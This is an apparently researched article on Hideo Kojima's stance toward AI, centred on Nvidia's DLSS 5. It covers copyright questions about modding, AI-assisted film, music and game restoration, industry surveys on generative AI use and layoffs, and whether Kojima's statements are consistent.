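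A Japanese court might be stricter, since one held the seller of the memory card liable for what its customers did. But that card was meant "exclusively" for modifying one game, while RenoDX can add DLSS 5 to many. Someone who shared settings made specifically for *Death Stranding 2* would be closer to the seller of the card. In any of these places, Nvidia has the most straightforward complaint about copies of the leaked file, because the file is its own software.

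### A publisher that overrules its director

With an official version of DLSS 5, the publisher usually has the copyright owner's permission to change the game. In the United States, an employer is legally the author of what its employees make on the job, so Sherman concludes that an individual artist's consent is irrelevant to the copyright. In Japan, Article 15 leads to nearly the same result if the company is the author. A freelance director who counted as an author could object even after giving up the copyright, unless they had promised in the contract not to.

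Actors may have a separate claim. Sherman points out that a publisher can't consent on behalf of people who licensed only an accurate depiction of their faces. His example is the footballer Virgil van Dijk, whom critics thought DLSS 5 had turned into "a different person" in Nvidia's demonstration of *EA Sports FC*. The argument depends on each contract's wording, and Sherman had to assume what van Dijk's said. Japanese law also protects performers from changes to their performances, but only if the changes could harm their honour or reputation. Norman Reedus, who plays Sam, would struggle to show such harm if DLSS 5 only gave the character a few more wrinkles.

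Kojima is in a much stronger position than most directors. Sony would probably need his studio's agreement to add DLSS 5 to *Death Stranding 2*, unless their contract already allows it, and there is no sign that Sony wants to. Neither Sony nor Kojima Productions was among the nine publishers and developers that NVIDIA said would support the feature. A director employed by one of those nine companies would have to persuade the company not to use it, or have negotiated a right of approval before starting work.

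## How AI is changing restoration, remasters and artists' jobs in games

Kojima thought AI could colour old photographs, restore films and perhaps one day end remakes, but he disliked the idea of it doing all such work automatically. AI already does much of the repair in film and music, and modders now use it on old games. People still choose the source, decide how the original should look or sound, and catch mistakes. AI's effect on jobs is harder to establish. Game companies laid off many people in 2024 and 2025, but few of those workers said their employers had blamed AI.

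### From an old negative to a 4K film

A black-and-white photograph records how bright each part of a scene was but not its colour, so a red coat and a green one can come out the same grey. Someone colouring the picture by hand can ask the family about the coat, while an AI model picks a colour that similar coats had in the pictures it was trained on. The result may look convincing but be wrong. Kojima was happy with this use of AI, perhaps because a photographer with only black-and-white film never chose the colours, so adding them doesn't override an artistic choice.

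Restoring a film involves more decisions and far more pictures, since a two-hour film at 24 frames a second has about 173,000 frames. Restorers first look for the best surviving copy, ideally the original camera negative. They clean it, mend torn edges and scan it frame by frame. People still do this work, including choosing the copy, which matters a great deal because old prints often differ in length, damage and colour.

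Software does most of the next stage, repair. A speck of dust normally appears in only one frame, so a program can compare neighbouring frames to find the speck and replace it with the same part of the picture from the other frames. Restorers had such programs long before generative AI. Newer ones, trained on examples, can be better at telling damage from real detail. But a spark or a raindrop may also appear in a single frame, and the software sometimes erases it, so a restorer has to watch the result and put back any real detail it removed.

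Removing film grain requires more judgement because the tiny grains form the image, so removing them also removes some of the picture. An AI model can smooth the grain away and then sharpen what remains, adding pores or threads that resemble those in its training pictures. Restorers disagree about how far to go, which is a matter of taste.

A colourist then sets the brightness and colour of each shot. The colourist can't tell from the negative alone how the film should look, because the original makers adjusted the picture again when they printed copies for cinemas. F. W. Murnau shot night scenes of his 1922 vampire film *Nosferatu* in daylight, and the cinema prints had a blue tint to signal night. Many later copies were plain black and white, so the vampire, whom sunlight kills, seemed to walk about in daylight. Restorers recovered the tints from a surviving French print. A repair program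 given only a black-and-white copy would have detected no fault in the well-exposed daylight scene.

Kojima's claim that AI could "easily" restore old films is fair for dust and scratches but much weaker for grading, where his own worry about lighting applies. GamesRadar+ judged from DLSS 5 and other AI upscaling that AI is a long way from understanding an artist's intentions. That is true of the image tools restorers and players use, but less true of AI in general. A language model trained on writing about *Nosferatu* can explain why some of its scenes should be blue. If a film's makers left no notes, prints or interviews, both people and models have little evidence of what they intended.

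### Well-known works that AI helped to restore

James Cameron's *Aliens*, *The Abyss* and *True Lies* came out in new 4K versions, online in December 2023 and on disc in March 2024. Park Road Post, Peter Jackson's post-production company in New Zealand, used AI software to reduce grain and sharpen the picture, and Cameron approved the results. Many reviewers admired how clean the films looked. Others complained of waxy skin and unnaturally hard edges, especially in *True Lies*, but Cameron dismissed the complaints.

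These releases meet Kojima's condition for possibly accepting AI, since the director controlled its use on his own films. Viewers still argued about them. A director's approval in 2023 doesn't prove that the picture matches what he wanted in 1986. He also didn't make *Aliens* alone, and its cinematographer, Adrian Biddle, had died in 2005.

The Beatles' "Now and Then" had a warmer reception. John Lennon recorded the song at home in the late 1970s on a cassette that mixed his voice with his piano and an electrical hum. The other three Beatles tried to finish it in 1995 but gave up, partly because they couldn't isolate his voice. Jackson's team later extracted it with software they had developed for a Beatles documentary and trained to tell voices and instruments apart. Paul McCartney and Ringo Starr recorded new parts, kept George Harrison's guitar from 1995 and added strings. The record reached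 number one in Britain in November 2023 and won a Grammy in 2025.

Before the release, some people assumed that AI would imitate Lennon's voice, and McCartney had to explain that nothing on the record was synthetic. The software did one step that engineers had been unable to do, which created work for musicians, engineers and an arranger. The record is the best case for the benefits Kojima described, though two members of the band were alive to make the decisions.

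For the 2021 reissue of three *Grand Theft Auto* games from the early 2000s, the developer, Grove Street Games, used AI to enlarge thousands of old textures. This process fills in detail missing from the blurred originals, and it can get small lettering wrong. Players found misspelt shop signs, along with strange-looking characters and many ordinary bugs unrelated to AI. Rockstar, the publisher, apologised about a week after launch and put the original versions back on sale.

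The new version of *San Andreas* also let players see much further, even from one city to the next. The original's haze had hidden how little of the world an old console could draw, but it had also made a small map feel like a whole state. Later updates brought fog back, and one in 2024 added a "classic lighting" option based on the original skies. Players missed the haze even though it began as a technical limit, the kind of constraint Nvidia argues DLSS 5 removes for artists.

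A more radical adaptation, of *The Wizard of Oz* (1939), opened in August 2025 at the Sphere, a Las Vegas venue with a huge screen that curves around the audience. The venue's owners made it with Google and Warner Bros., using generative models to sharpen the picture and extend it past the edges of the original frame. The models invented scenery and the parts of actors' bodies that the camera had cut off. The new version is also about a quarter shorter. Many film lovers objected, but the show sold more than a million tickets. Large teams of artists supervised the work, but none of them had made the original film. This is what Kojima said he wouldn't want for his own work, someone else "changing it too much".

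### Remastering old games with RTX Remix

Nvidia's remastering tool, RTX Remix, captures the shapes and textures of an old game as it runs, so modders can replace them without the game's source code. According to Nvidia's *RTX Remix* page, modders can then improve the captured material, relight the scenes and see the changes live. The new lighting uses path tracing, which simulates how light bounces around a scene. A Remix project therefore deliberately replaces a game's original lighting, the element Kojima said he had chosen for a reason, and the modder takes over the original lighting artist's job.

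Early projects relied heavily on manual work. For *Portal: Prelude RTX*, Nicolas Grevet, who had created the original mod, and David Driver-Gomm turned its low-resolution material into high-resolution versions. NVIDIA's *Reborn, Remastered and Remixed* describes how they began by taking 360-degree screenshots of whole levels. For the much larger *Half-Life 2 RTX*, four established mod teams joined forces as Orbifold Studios to rebuild the game's materials, according to NVIDIA's *Announcing Half-Life 2 RTX, An RTX Remix Project*. An old texture is little more than a flat picture of a wall, but the new ones also record physical properties, such as how rough or metallic the surface is, so they react properly to the new lights.

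AI now does part of the work of remastering games. Modders can make 4K textures themselves or have a generative model enlarge the old ones fourfold, according to Notebookcheck. One such model, PBRFusion 3, came from the modder NightRaven. If "fourfold" applies to both width and height, the AI supplies 15 of every 16 pixels, and small lettering carries the same risk as in *Grand Theft Auto*. In June 2026 Nvidia went further with RTX Remix Skills, which lets people without coding experience guide AI agents through a remaster. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX Remix Skills lets modders without coding skills use AI agents* gives *Dark Souls* and *Titanfall 2* as examples.

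DLSS 5 arrived in RTX Remix 1.6 in late October 2026. In *Featured News* (2026), NVIDIA invites modders to add it to existing projects and promises faster material generation. HardverFokusz.hu's *Megérkezett az NVIDIA RTX Remix 1.6 és a DLSS 5* (2026) reports that community projects such as *Fallout 4 RTX* demonstrated the feature. Meikleham sounded less convinced and put "enhance" in quotation marks in his headline.

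Nvidia still used professional artists for the showpiece of the same update, a path-traced version of *Minecraft*. The studio Blockworks built a world for it, and Nvidia's own Lightspeed Studios made a pack of high-resolution materials, according to PC Format's *Minecraft z path tracingiem. NVIDIA udostępniła RTX Remix 1.6* (2026).

Probably few paid artists have lost their jobs to these remasters so far, because most modders are volunteers who work on games that no publisher planned to update. By the official release in March 2025, more than 30,000 modders had tried Remix and over a million people had played the results, according to NVIDIA's *Half-Life 2 RTX Playable Demo Out Now*. PC mods of all kinds are downloaded more than five billion times a year, according to Usmani's *Drop It Like It’s Mod*. Paid work would be at risk if publishers used the same tools, or decided that a free fan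 version left no market for an official one.

### Old games with DLSS 5 on

Łysoń (2026) asked in *Takie wykorzystanie DLSS 5.0 mnie fascynuje. Czy właśnie zabijamy remastery?* whether AI is killing the remaster, almost the same question Kojima raised a month later. Łysoń had sharply criticised DLSS 5 in March, but videos of it running on old games changed his mind about that use.

His main example was *Gothic*, a gloomy role-playing game from 2001, in a fan-made version that runs on a modern engine. Characters no longer looked like evenly lit blocks, and wood, rock and leather gained depth. He thought the heavier shadows suited the game's grim prison colony. He was equally impressed by the street-racing games *Need for Speed: Underground*, *Underground 2* and *Most Wanted*, whose neon signs, shiny paint and wet asphalt give the model plenty of light to work with. These games also focus more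 on the world than on characters, where he finds that AI almost always leaves visible traces.

But he said that DLSS 5 doesn't rebuild a game's shapes or turn an old brick texture into an 8K one. The cars in *Underground* keep their 2003 bodywork, and the buildings stay simple. Players notice this less at high speed, which is partly why DLSS 5 works so well in racing games. Łysoń concluded that *Gothic* didn't look like a true remake, or at times even a typical remaster. He compared the result to the way people remember the game from twenty years ago.

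His examples suggest that DLSS 5 can give a player with the right graphics card one part of a remaster, the modern lighting, within minutes. A remake also needs new models, animation, voices and often new level design, and DLSS 5 provides none of them. Combined with Remix's AI textures and agents, it can do more of this work, but people still have to direct the agents and choose among the results. Official remasters that offer little beyond a sharper picture and better light are most at risk.

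### A restorer's tool and an unattended process

Kojima objected most firmly to AI doing everything "automatically", and the cases above differ in how close they came to that. AI is a restorer's tool rather than an unattended process when people know what the result should look like and check it before release. The Beatles' engineers did both. In the *Grand Theft Auto* reissue, people were nominally in charge, but so many faults reached players that nobody can have checked all the signs.

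A player who adds DLSS 5 to a game with a mod has to supervise the changes while playing, because each frame appears a few hundredths of a second after the engine renders it, too soon for anyone to approve it first. The player can lower a slider after seeing an odd face, but may never have seen the scene's original lighting. Players can undo the change by turning the feature off, since the game itself stays intact. Film viewers can't go back so easily if a studio restores a film badly and then withdraws the older version.

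### The work that DLSS 5 adds

The official version of DLSS 5 needs finished art because it only changes frames already rendered from artists' models, textures and lights. Nvidia also advises studios to start with ray tracing, which discourages them from cutting corners. When the feature reached *Where Winds Meet* on 24 November, Nvidia described it as "tuned by developers", which means extra work for them.

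Suppose a game has 600 cutscene shots and an artist needs five minutes to compare each one with DLSS 5 off and on. With these invented numbers, one pass would take 50 hours, not counting corrections or scenes in which the player moves the camera. Somebody should repeat the check if the studio adopts a new version of the model. That is still little work compared with the years a large team spends on a game, so DLSS 5 adds some work for artists without creating many jobs.

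A studio could in theory save labour by leaving skin and hair unfinished and letting DLSS 5 improve them. That would be a bad choice at present, because only players with a recent Nvidia card or a streaming subscription would see the improved faces, and everyone on a PlayStation 5 would see the unfinished ones. Studios will be more tempted if consoles and cheaper cards gain something similar. A publisher might then ask why it pays for detail that a model can add, and could cite Nvidia's argument that DLSS 5 supplies what artists had to leave out.

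Automation can shift work between people even when the total hours stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that restoring a film takes 1,000 hours of repair and 500 hours of other work, such as scanning, grading and checking. If AI cuts repair to 250 hours, the film takes 750 hours in total, half as many as before. A company that then restores twice as many films keeps its total hours, but repair hours fall by half and hours for the other work double. Whether companies restore more films when the cost falls depends on demand.

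### How many game workers use generative AI

Surveys of the game industry cover game artists, the group that headlines brought into Kojima's remark, but not the film restorers and music remasterers he mentioned last. The largest recent survey, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), reports answers from more than 2,300 people. It comes from the organisers of the Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual gathering in San Francisco.

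Of those surveyed, 36 per cent used generative AI at work, including 30 per cent at game studios and 58 per cent at publishers, marketing firms and support companies. Among senior managers, 47 per cent used it, compared with 29 per cent of the people below them. Of those who used it, 81 per cent did so for research and brainstorming, and about half for e-mails and similar daily tasks or for help with code. Only 19 per cent of users, or about 7 per cent of everyone surveyed, generated game assets (models, textures and sounds).

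Among people in visual and technical arts, 64 per cent said generative AI was harming the industry, compared with 63 per cent of designers and writers, 59 per cent of programmers and 52 per cent of all respondents. With about 370 artists in the sample, the one-point gap between them and the designers and writers is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between them and the whole sample is probably real. Only 7 per cent of all respondents thought the effect was positive, compared with 19 per cent of executives, who decide what a studio buys.

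Respondents' comments explain some of the hostility. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." A solo developer in Washington state, also an artist, said they couldn't compete without AI but refused to put its output into a game. An audio director in New York said that nothing AI made at their studio reached players. About 16 per cent of respondents worked at companies that banned generative AI, and 6 per cent at companies that required it.

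A separate survey by the Game Developer Collective and the research firm Omdia found that AI use had fallen from 36 per cent of developers in early 2025 to 29 per cent in early 2026. Outlook Respawn's *AI in video games* also reports that 47 per cent of the developers said AI could harm the quality of games, while 11 per cent said it could improve it. The 29 per cent is close to GDC's 30 per cent for people at studios, so the two surveys agree fairly well for similar groups.

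The share of GDC survey respondents with negative views of AI rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026, but the organisers changed the survey that year and warn that comparisons between years are unreliable. Respondents answered around the end of 2025, before Nvidia announced DLSS 5 and much stronger AI models came out, so AI use may well be higher now.

Only 1 per cent of GDC's respondents, or about two dozen people, were in Japan, Kojima's own country, compared with 54 per cent in the United States. The Japanese industry association CESA surveyed its member companies in 2025, and about half of those that answered said they used generative AI in development, with images among the most common uses. This doesn't prove that Japanese artists use AI more than Americans do, because a company counts as a user if a single team tries the technology, whereas GDC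 asked individuals about their own jobs. GDC's closest equivalent is the 52 per cent who said that somebody at their company used it, about the same as the Japanese figure.

### Layoffs and their stated causes

In GDC's survey, 28 per cent of respondents had lost a job to layoffs in the previous two years, and 17 per cent in the last twelve months. Almost half of those laid off had not found new work. GDC asked people affected by layoffs to choose up to three reasons the company had given.

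| Reason the company gave | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Restructuring | 43% |
| Budget cuts | 38% |
| Market conditions | 38% |
| Cancelled project | 32% |
| Change of strategy | 31% |
| Completed project | 8% |
| Automation or AI | 6% |
| Merger or acquisition | 6% |
| Tariffs or rising costs | 6% |
| Other | 7% |
| No reason given | 4% |

Respondents ticked two reasons on average, so the 6 per cent who heard AI given as a reason may have heard another too. If these answers are roughly right, AI was a minor stated cause of the 2025 layoffs.

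But companies choose what to tell the people they dismiss. "Restructuring" could describe a plan to replace twenty artists with five artists and an image generator. A company has reason not to mention AI if it fears angering players, and may exaggerate AI's role if it wants to impress investors. When GDC asked respondents for their own explanations, the answers included AI tools, mismanagement, greed and tariffs. One business director reported losing a job to AI and knowing "countless others" who had.

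AI can also lead to job losses without doing anyone's work. A senior programmer in India wrote that investors wanted quick returns so that they could move their money into generative AI. If an artist's project ends for that reason, the artist has lost a job because of AI, though the company would probably record it as a budget cut.

The published figures don't break down the reasons for layoffs by occupation, so we can't tell from them whether artists were given AI as a reason more often than programmers were. Designers and writers had the highest layoff rate of the past year, at 20 per cent, so the rate for artists was no higher. A survey of layoffs also doesn't count work that companies never offer, such as a concept art commission that would once have gone to a freelancer. Students may be the first to notice this missing work. Three quarters of the 50 whom GDC surveyed worried about finding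 work, citing AI, a shortage of junior posts and competition from experienced people who had been laid off.

Official statistics rarely count game artists separately over several years, which makes it hard to measure AI's effect on their jobs. The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, groups them with special effects artists and animators, many of whom work in film and television. Even if employment in that group clearly fell, the cause could be AI, high interest rates or fewer new productions.

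### What union contracts cover

The best-known union terms on AI in games protect performers. Members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike against major game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI, and approved a new contract a year later. The contract requires companies to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica of their voice or performance, and to disclose how they use the replica. Actors can also suspend their consent during a strike.

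Terms like these do not protect lighting artists, who have no voice or face in the game to license. Microsoft has a different kind of agreement with the union representing game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax. The company must give notice when AI might affect members' work and negotiate if the union asks. This gives testers a chance to bargain before a tool arrives, but no right to refuse it. A similar agreement for artists could require talks before a studio adopted DLSS 5 and reserve the tuning for the people who had lit the scenes.

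## How the remark fits Kojima's other statements on AI

Kojima has discussed AI in about a dozen interviews and talks since early 2025, and most of his statements agree with one another. He wants AI to do tedious work under an artist's direction, and he doesn't want it to replace the artist or alter finished work uninvited. Two of the reporters who covered his October podcast thought he kept changing his mind. Parker called his opinion "ever-evolving" and wrote that he had "flip-flopped", and Wyciślak-Swoboda's headline says he can't make up his mind about AI. An AI-generated film for the fashion company Prada, in which he appeared in May 2026, is much harder to reconcile with his stated views.

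### What he said in 2025

Kojima gave his fullest account of AI and art in hube magazine's interview *Hideo Kojima* (2025), before *Death Stranding 2* came out. He said AI can only process, refine and organise what already exists. He called the result a "second brew", probably from a Japanese idiom that compares a rehash to steeping the same leaves twice. In his view, AI could manage sequels, remakes, formulaic blockbusters and imitations of dead artists, but couldn't yet create something nobody had imagined, though it might in 50 years.

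Until then, he said, the human role is "to compete with AI". He compared this to racing against a ghost, a recording of an earlier lap that some racing games show on the track. People set a new record, AI absorbs the data and follows, and people have to move ahead again.

Kojima spoke at a conference in Riyadh in August 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Big in Japan and across the globe*. There he made the comparison that comes first in Parker's list of shifting opinions. The Express Tribune's *Kojima compares the impact of AI on games* (2025) quotes him naming three big changes in games: the move from 2D to 3D, internet play, and now AI. This comparison treats AI as important but doesn't show whether he likes it. He also said he didn't mean only ChatGPT, and mentioned AI that learns from the way people play.

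Kojima already had mixed feelings about AI before Nvidia announced DLSS 5. Automaton West's *Death Stranding 2 is Hideo Kojima's way of telling us* (2025) reports that he was anxious about people letting the internet and AI make their decisions. In an interview with the Washington Post, he said AI might help teach people to cope with too much information. But he also complained that films, games and music no longer feel special when they stream endlessly, and expected AI to speed this up, according to GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima says AI could "play a role"*.

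Kojima made the "friend" remark in October 2025. Reporters usually cite it as an interview with Wired Japan, but Palumbo explains in *Hideo Kojima Sees Creating Together with AI* that it came from a brief Instagram reel. Kojima said many people use AI to come up with ideas, whereas he thought of it "as more of a friend". He would lead the creative part and AI would handle tedious tasks, saving time and money. Notebookcheck's *Hideo Kojima says AI is “a friend,” not a threat to creativity* lists animation, motion capture and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters among these tasks. The quoted lines mention none of them, so the examples may be the outlet's own.

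Kojima also said in the reel that he wanted to "stay one step ahead". Palumbo takes this to mean that AI would help him do that. Given the racing ghost, Kojima more likely meant staying one step ahead of AI.

The same month, he predicted that AI would make remakes and sequels. MP1st's *Hideo Kojima Thinks AI Will Eventually Create Remakes and Sequels* (2025) reports that he told Rolling Stone Brasil there was nothing wrong with such works as business, but it would be dangerous for the industry to make nothing else. In December he compared AI to the smartphone and saw no point in telling people not to use it, according to GamingBolt's *Metal Gear Solid Creator Believes We Can’t Go Back to a World* (2025).

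He gave CNN a more concrete idea that December. A hundred players have a hundred ways of moving and handling the controls, he said, and AI could compensate for the differences. It could also adapt enemies' behaviour to each player's experience and habits. He was "more interested" in this than in having AI create visuals, according to TweakTown's *Kojima won't use AI to create art*, though the headline overstates that preference as a refusal. The Express Tribune's *Hideo Kojima outlines role for Ai in games at Kojima Productions* (2025) claims this is the only way he would consider using AI in his games, but his studio had already used machine learning to make the faces in *Death Stranding 2*.

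### The machine-learning rig

Kojima told the Riyadh conference that his team had scanned its actors and built "an AI machine learning rig", taking a lot of time to make sure they would "move analog in a way". *Kojima Used an AI Learning Rig on Death Stranding 2* (Kicevski, 2025) quotes the passage. Notebookcheck names Elle Fanning and Shioli Kutsuna among the actors. A rig is the set of controls that moves a digital character, for example by raising an eyebrow or opening the jaw. In a machine-learning rig, software typically learns from scans of a real person how the skin should move as the expression changes.

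He had described the order of the work at the Cannes film festival that May. He says in the transcript from Gamereactor's *Hideo Kojima & Fatih Akin* (2025) that a scan takes about nine months to arrive. The team then builds the rig, records the actor's performance or voice, and finally corrects the face by hand to make it more accurate.

This is the studio's best-documented use of AI. Like DLSS 5, it used a trained neural network to make a digital face more lifelike. But the studio's software worked from scans of the actor being portrayed, and the studio's artists corrected the result before anyone played the game. DLSS 5 relies on what it has learned about faces in general, and when a mod adds it to a game, no studio artist sees the image before the player does.

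Kojima wasn't satisfied with the faces, either. He called them "okay" in Riyadh and said he wanted his next project to be more realistic. He shares the aim Nvidia advertises for DLSS 5, so he probably doesn't object to realism itself.

### The Prada film

In March 2026, after Nvidia announced DLSS 5, Kojima reposted a jibe at it, according to the British site indy100. The repost suggests that he had doubts about the technology months before the podcast, though it doesn't show what he disliked, if anything.

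Two months later, he appeared in the Prada film. The six-minute film shows AI-generated versions of Kojima and Nicolas Winding Refn, the director who lent his face to Heartman. They travel through space, crash-land on an alien planet and end up at the Chelsea Hotel in New York. The film advertised a Prada event in early June that included their exhibition Satellites II at the hotel. The exhibition was deliberately analogue, with cassette players and old television sets, according to tbreak (2026).

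Kojima and Refn's first Satellites installation, in Tokyo in 2025, had already used AI in a small way that few people would count as AI making art. Refn explains in 032c's *Are Video Games the New Movies?* that visitors could take home cassettes of the two men's conversation, translated by AI into other languages.

Sources disagree about Kojima's part in the film. PC Gamer's *Hideo Kojima finally gets to go to space* says he made it with Refn. Destructoid says that Refn made it, that Kojima "apparently had little part in it", and that Kojima never shared it on his social media. The other evidence mostly supports Destructoid. Refn's studio, ByNWR, released the teaser, according to Creative Bloq's *AI Hideo Kojima wears Prada in controversial sci-fi campaign*. In his statement in OpenCritic's *Kojima "Not Interested" In AI Despite Recently Appearing In AI-Generated Short Film*, Refn says his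 friendship with Kojima inspired the film but names Prada as the collaborator.

Even so, Kojima presumably agreed to the use of his face, since the film promoted his own exhibition and none of these outlets reports a complaint from him.

Many fans hated the film. Some thought it clashed with the *Metal Gear Solid* games, which warn against relying on technology and AI-driven systems of control, according to TweakTown's *Hideo Kojima calls AI a 'janitor for creative chores'*. But Kojima rejects that reading of *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001), the best-known example. PC Gamer's *Hideo Kojima says MGS2 was never about AI* (2025) reports that he said in December 2025 that people often mistake the game for a story about AI, when it is about digital society and data "gaining a will of its own". He called this "a future I didn't desire". The game is therefore poor evidence of what he thinks about image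 generators.

### "Not interested" in June 2026

Kojima spoke to the Washington Post again for an article about the New York exhibition. "Maybe AI could create art," he said, "but while I live, I don't think I'll see it." He added, "I'm not interested in it."

Parker treats this as a reversal by Kojima. But in context, "it" most naturally refers to art created by AI, which he had also put decades away in the 2025 hube interview. Wyciślak-Swoboda reports the June remark as a claim that AI will never create real art, but Kojima was less absolute, saying he didn't know what would happen in 50 or 100 years.

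The same article also shows that Kojima still approved of AI for other work. According to the Post, he thinks AI works best "as a janitor for creative chores" and that people should stay involved in making art. The janitor phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase, although TweakTown's headline attributes it to Kojima. Kotaku's *Hideo Kojima says he's not interested in AI* recognised this view as a restatement of the "friend" remark. Parker's October article for the same outlet leaves it out. Although "friend" and "janitor" are very different words, both describe a helper that does tedious work.

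The timing of Kojima's remark raised suspicions that criticism of the film had changed his mind. Wolens doubts this in *After everyone hated his AI Prada ad*, because Kojima never publicly changed his position when people criticised his visit to Saudi Arabia. That argument rests only on Kojima's character. His similar statements from 2025 are better evidence, because he made them a year before the backlash in May 2026.

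### The interview after the podcast

Kojima answered questions on 30 October 2026 at a press preview of Kojima Productions' tenth-anniversary exhibition in Tokyo. The Japanese site Game*Spark published the interview on 1 November.

The site's writer, もぐ水 (2026), took the title *「作っている過程が本当のものづくり」* from Kojima's words, which mean roughly that the process of making something is the real creation. The last word, *monozukuri*, literally means "making things" and suggests craftsmanship.

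Kojima began with the benefits, as he had on the podcast. According to Đorđe P., he said Photoshop and word processors had made work much more efficient, and that AI now lets people meet deadlines even faster, which he also thought was great. But he said the fun of drawing lies in the process, not in the finished picture, and compared it to building with Lego or model kits. He said that prompting a computer repeatedly until it produces the right image was "not a form of creation that I find particularly interesting". He was describing one way of using AI, though headline writers have applied the phrase to AI in general.

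GamesRadar+'s *Metal Gear creator Hideo Kojima says he'll be dead by then* gives the rest of the argument in Automaton's English translation. Kojima expected things to be fine for the next five to ten years, but feared that unrestricted AI might then start to play a key role even in creative work. He said efficiency makes sense for someone who only wants a product, but trial and error gets his adrenaline pumping. "I don't want a future where that aspect is lost," he said.

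He also said he "won't be around anymore" by then and would like to pass the torch to younger people. The headline presents this as a reference to his death, but at 63 he could equally have meant retirement.

In the interview, Kojima was defending the experience of making a work, whereas on the podcast he was defending finished work against changes. An image generator threatens that experience even if its pictures are exactly what the director wanted. DLSS 5 doesn't threaten it directly, since a player turns it on after the artists have finished.

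### Has he changed his mind?

Interviewers have asked Kojima very different questions about AI, so differences among his answers don't necessarily mean he changed his mind. The table compares his main statements and actions by what the AI does, who directs it and whose work it changes.

| Occasion | What the AI does | Who directs it | Whose work it changes | Kojima's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
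| Face rig for *Death Stranding 2* | Helps digital faces move | His studio | His own, before release | Used it, wants more realism |
| "Friend" remark, October 2025 | Tedious tasks | Kojima | His own | In favour |
| Rolling Stone Brasil, October 2025 | Makes remakes and sequels | Not stated | Existing works | Expects it |
| CNN, December 2025 | Adapts controls and enemies to the player | Presumably his studio | His own | In favour |
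| Prada film, May 2026 | Generates the pictures | Refn | No finished work, but it uses Kojima's face | Apparently allowed it |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Creates art | Not stated | Nobody's | Not interested |
| Podcast, October 2026 | Alters a finished picture | Someone else, or the AI itself | His own | Against, with possible exceptions |
| Interview, 30 October 2026 | Makes pictures from prompts | The person prompting | Nobody's | Uninteresting, and a worry for the future |

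Every use of AI that Kojima clearly favours involves his own game, with him or his studio in charge. DLSS 4 fits this pattern too, because Kojima Productions chose to include it in the PC version. He loses interest when AI makes the art, and he objects when someone else uses it to change what he has made. Nearly all of these cases therefore fit the rule that AI may do chores under the artist's direction but shouldn't create the work or change it without the artist's permission.

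A rule drawn from Kojima's statements will fit most of them, so a better test is whether he has done anything that contradicts it. He would have contradicted it by welcoming the players' altered pictures, for instance, or by announcing that AI would design a character for his next game. There is no sign that he did either. He had also stated half of the rule in October 2025, when he said that he would lead the creative part.

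The other half, about uninvited editing, first appears clearly in 2026. Before DLSS 5, hardly anyone could have redrawn every frame of his game while playing it, so he had little reason to discuss the possibility. This half adds to his earlier view without contradicting it.

"Flip-flopped" is therefore mostly wrong. Wyciślak-Swoboda is fairer in her closing lines, writing that AI is so new and controversial that people struggle to form a clear opinion. Kojima's emphasis has changed, however. In 2025 he spoke mainly about what AI could do for games, and by the end of October 2026 he was speaking more about what people might lose.

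### What the rule doesn't explain

The Prada film is the clearest exception to Kojima's view that artists should direct AI and use it for chores. Refn, an artist, was in charge, but generating a film's pictures is not a chore. Only five months earlier, Kojima had told CNN that AI-made visuals interested him less than other uses.

Kojima had borrowed Refn's face for Heartman, so lending his own in return may have seemed natural between friends. But when a director only lends his likeness to the *Death Stranding* games, an actor performs the character, as GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima used "an AI machine learning rig"* explains. In the film, AI generated the Kojima that viewers saw. His best defence is that he neither directed nor shared the film, and that letting a friend experiment isn't the same as endorsing the method. Even so, he let AI-generated pictures of himself be used to advertise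 an exhibition that bore his name, and he doesn't seem to have explained why. The charge of inconsistency is justified here, though it concerns his conduct more than his opinions.

Remakes are a smaller problem. In the 2025 hube interview, Kojima listed them among the derivative works AI could manage and said people should "let AI handle what it does best". On the podcast in 2026, he disliked the idea of AI one day doing all remastering and restoration automatically. He may have been thinking in 2025 as someone who makes new things and finds remakes dull, and in 2026 as the maker of an original that somebody else might alter. But a studio that followed his 2025 advice could easily produce the kind of remake he objected to in 2026.

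His idea for adaptive enemies also conflicts slightly with his dislike of AI that makes changes on its own. An enemy that adapts to the player could make a fight longer, easier or less frightening than Kojima planned, and he couldn't approve each change. He could probably accept this because his designers would set the limits, and because players expect a fight, unlike the lighting in a cutscene, to respond to them.

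The hardest question is what counts as a chore. Kojima wants AI to take over tedious tasks but doesn't want to lose trial and error, and the same work can involve both. Correcting the light on an actor's face shot by shot is slow and repetitive, so a producer looking for savings might well give it to AI, but Kojima defended that work on the podcast. As head of a studio, he also decides what counts as a chore for his employees, some of whom may enjoy the tasks he finds tedious.
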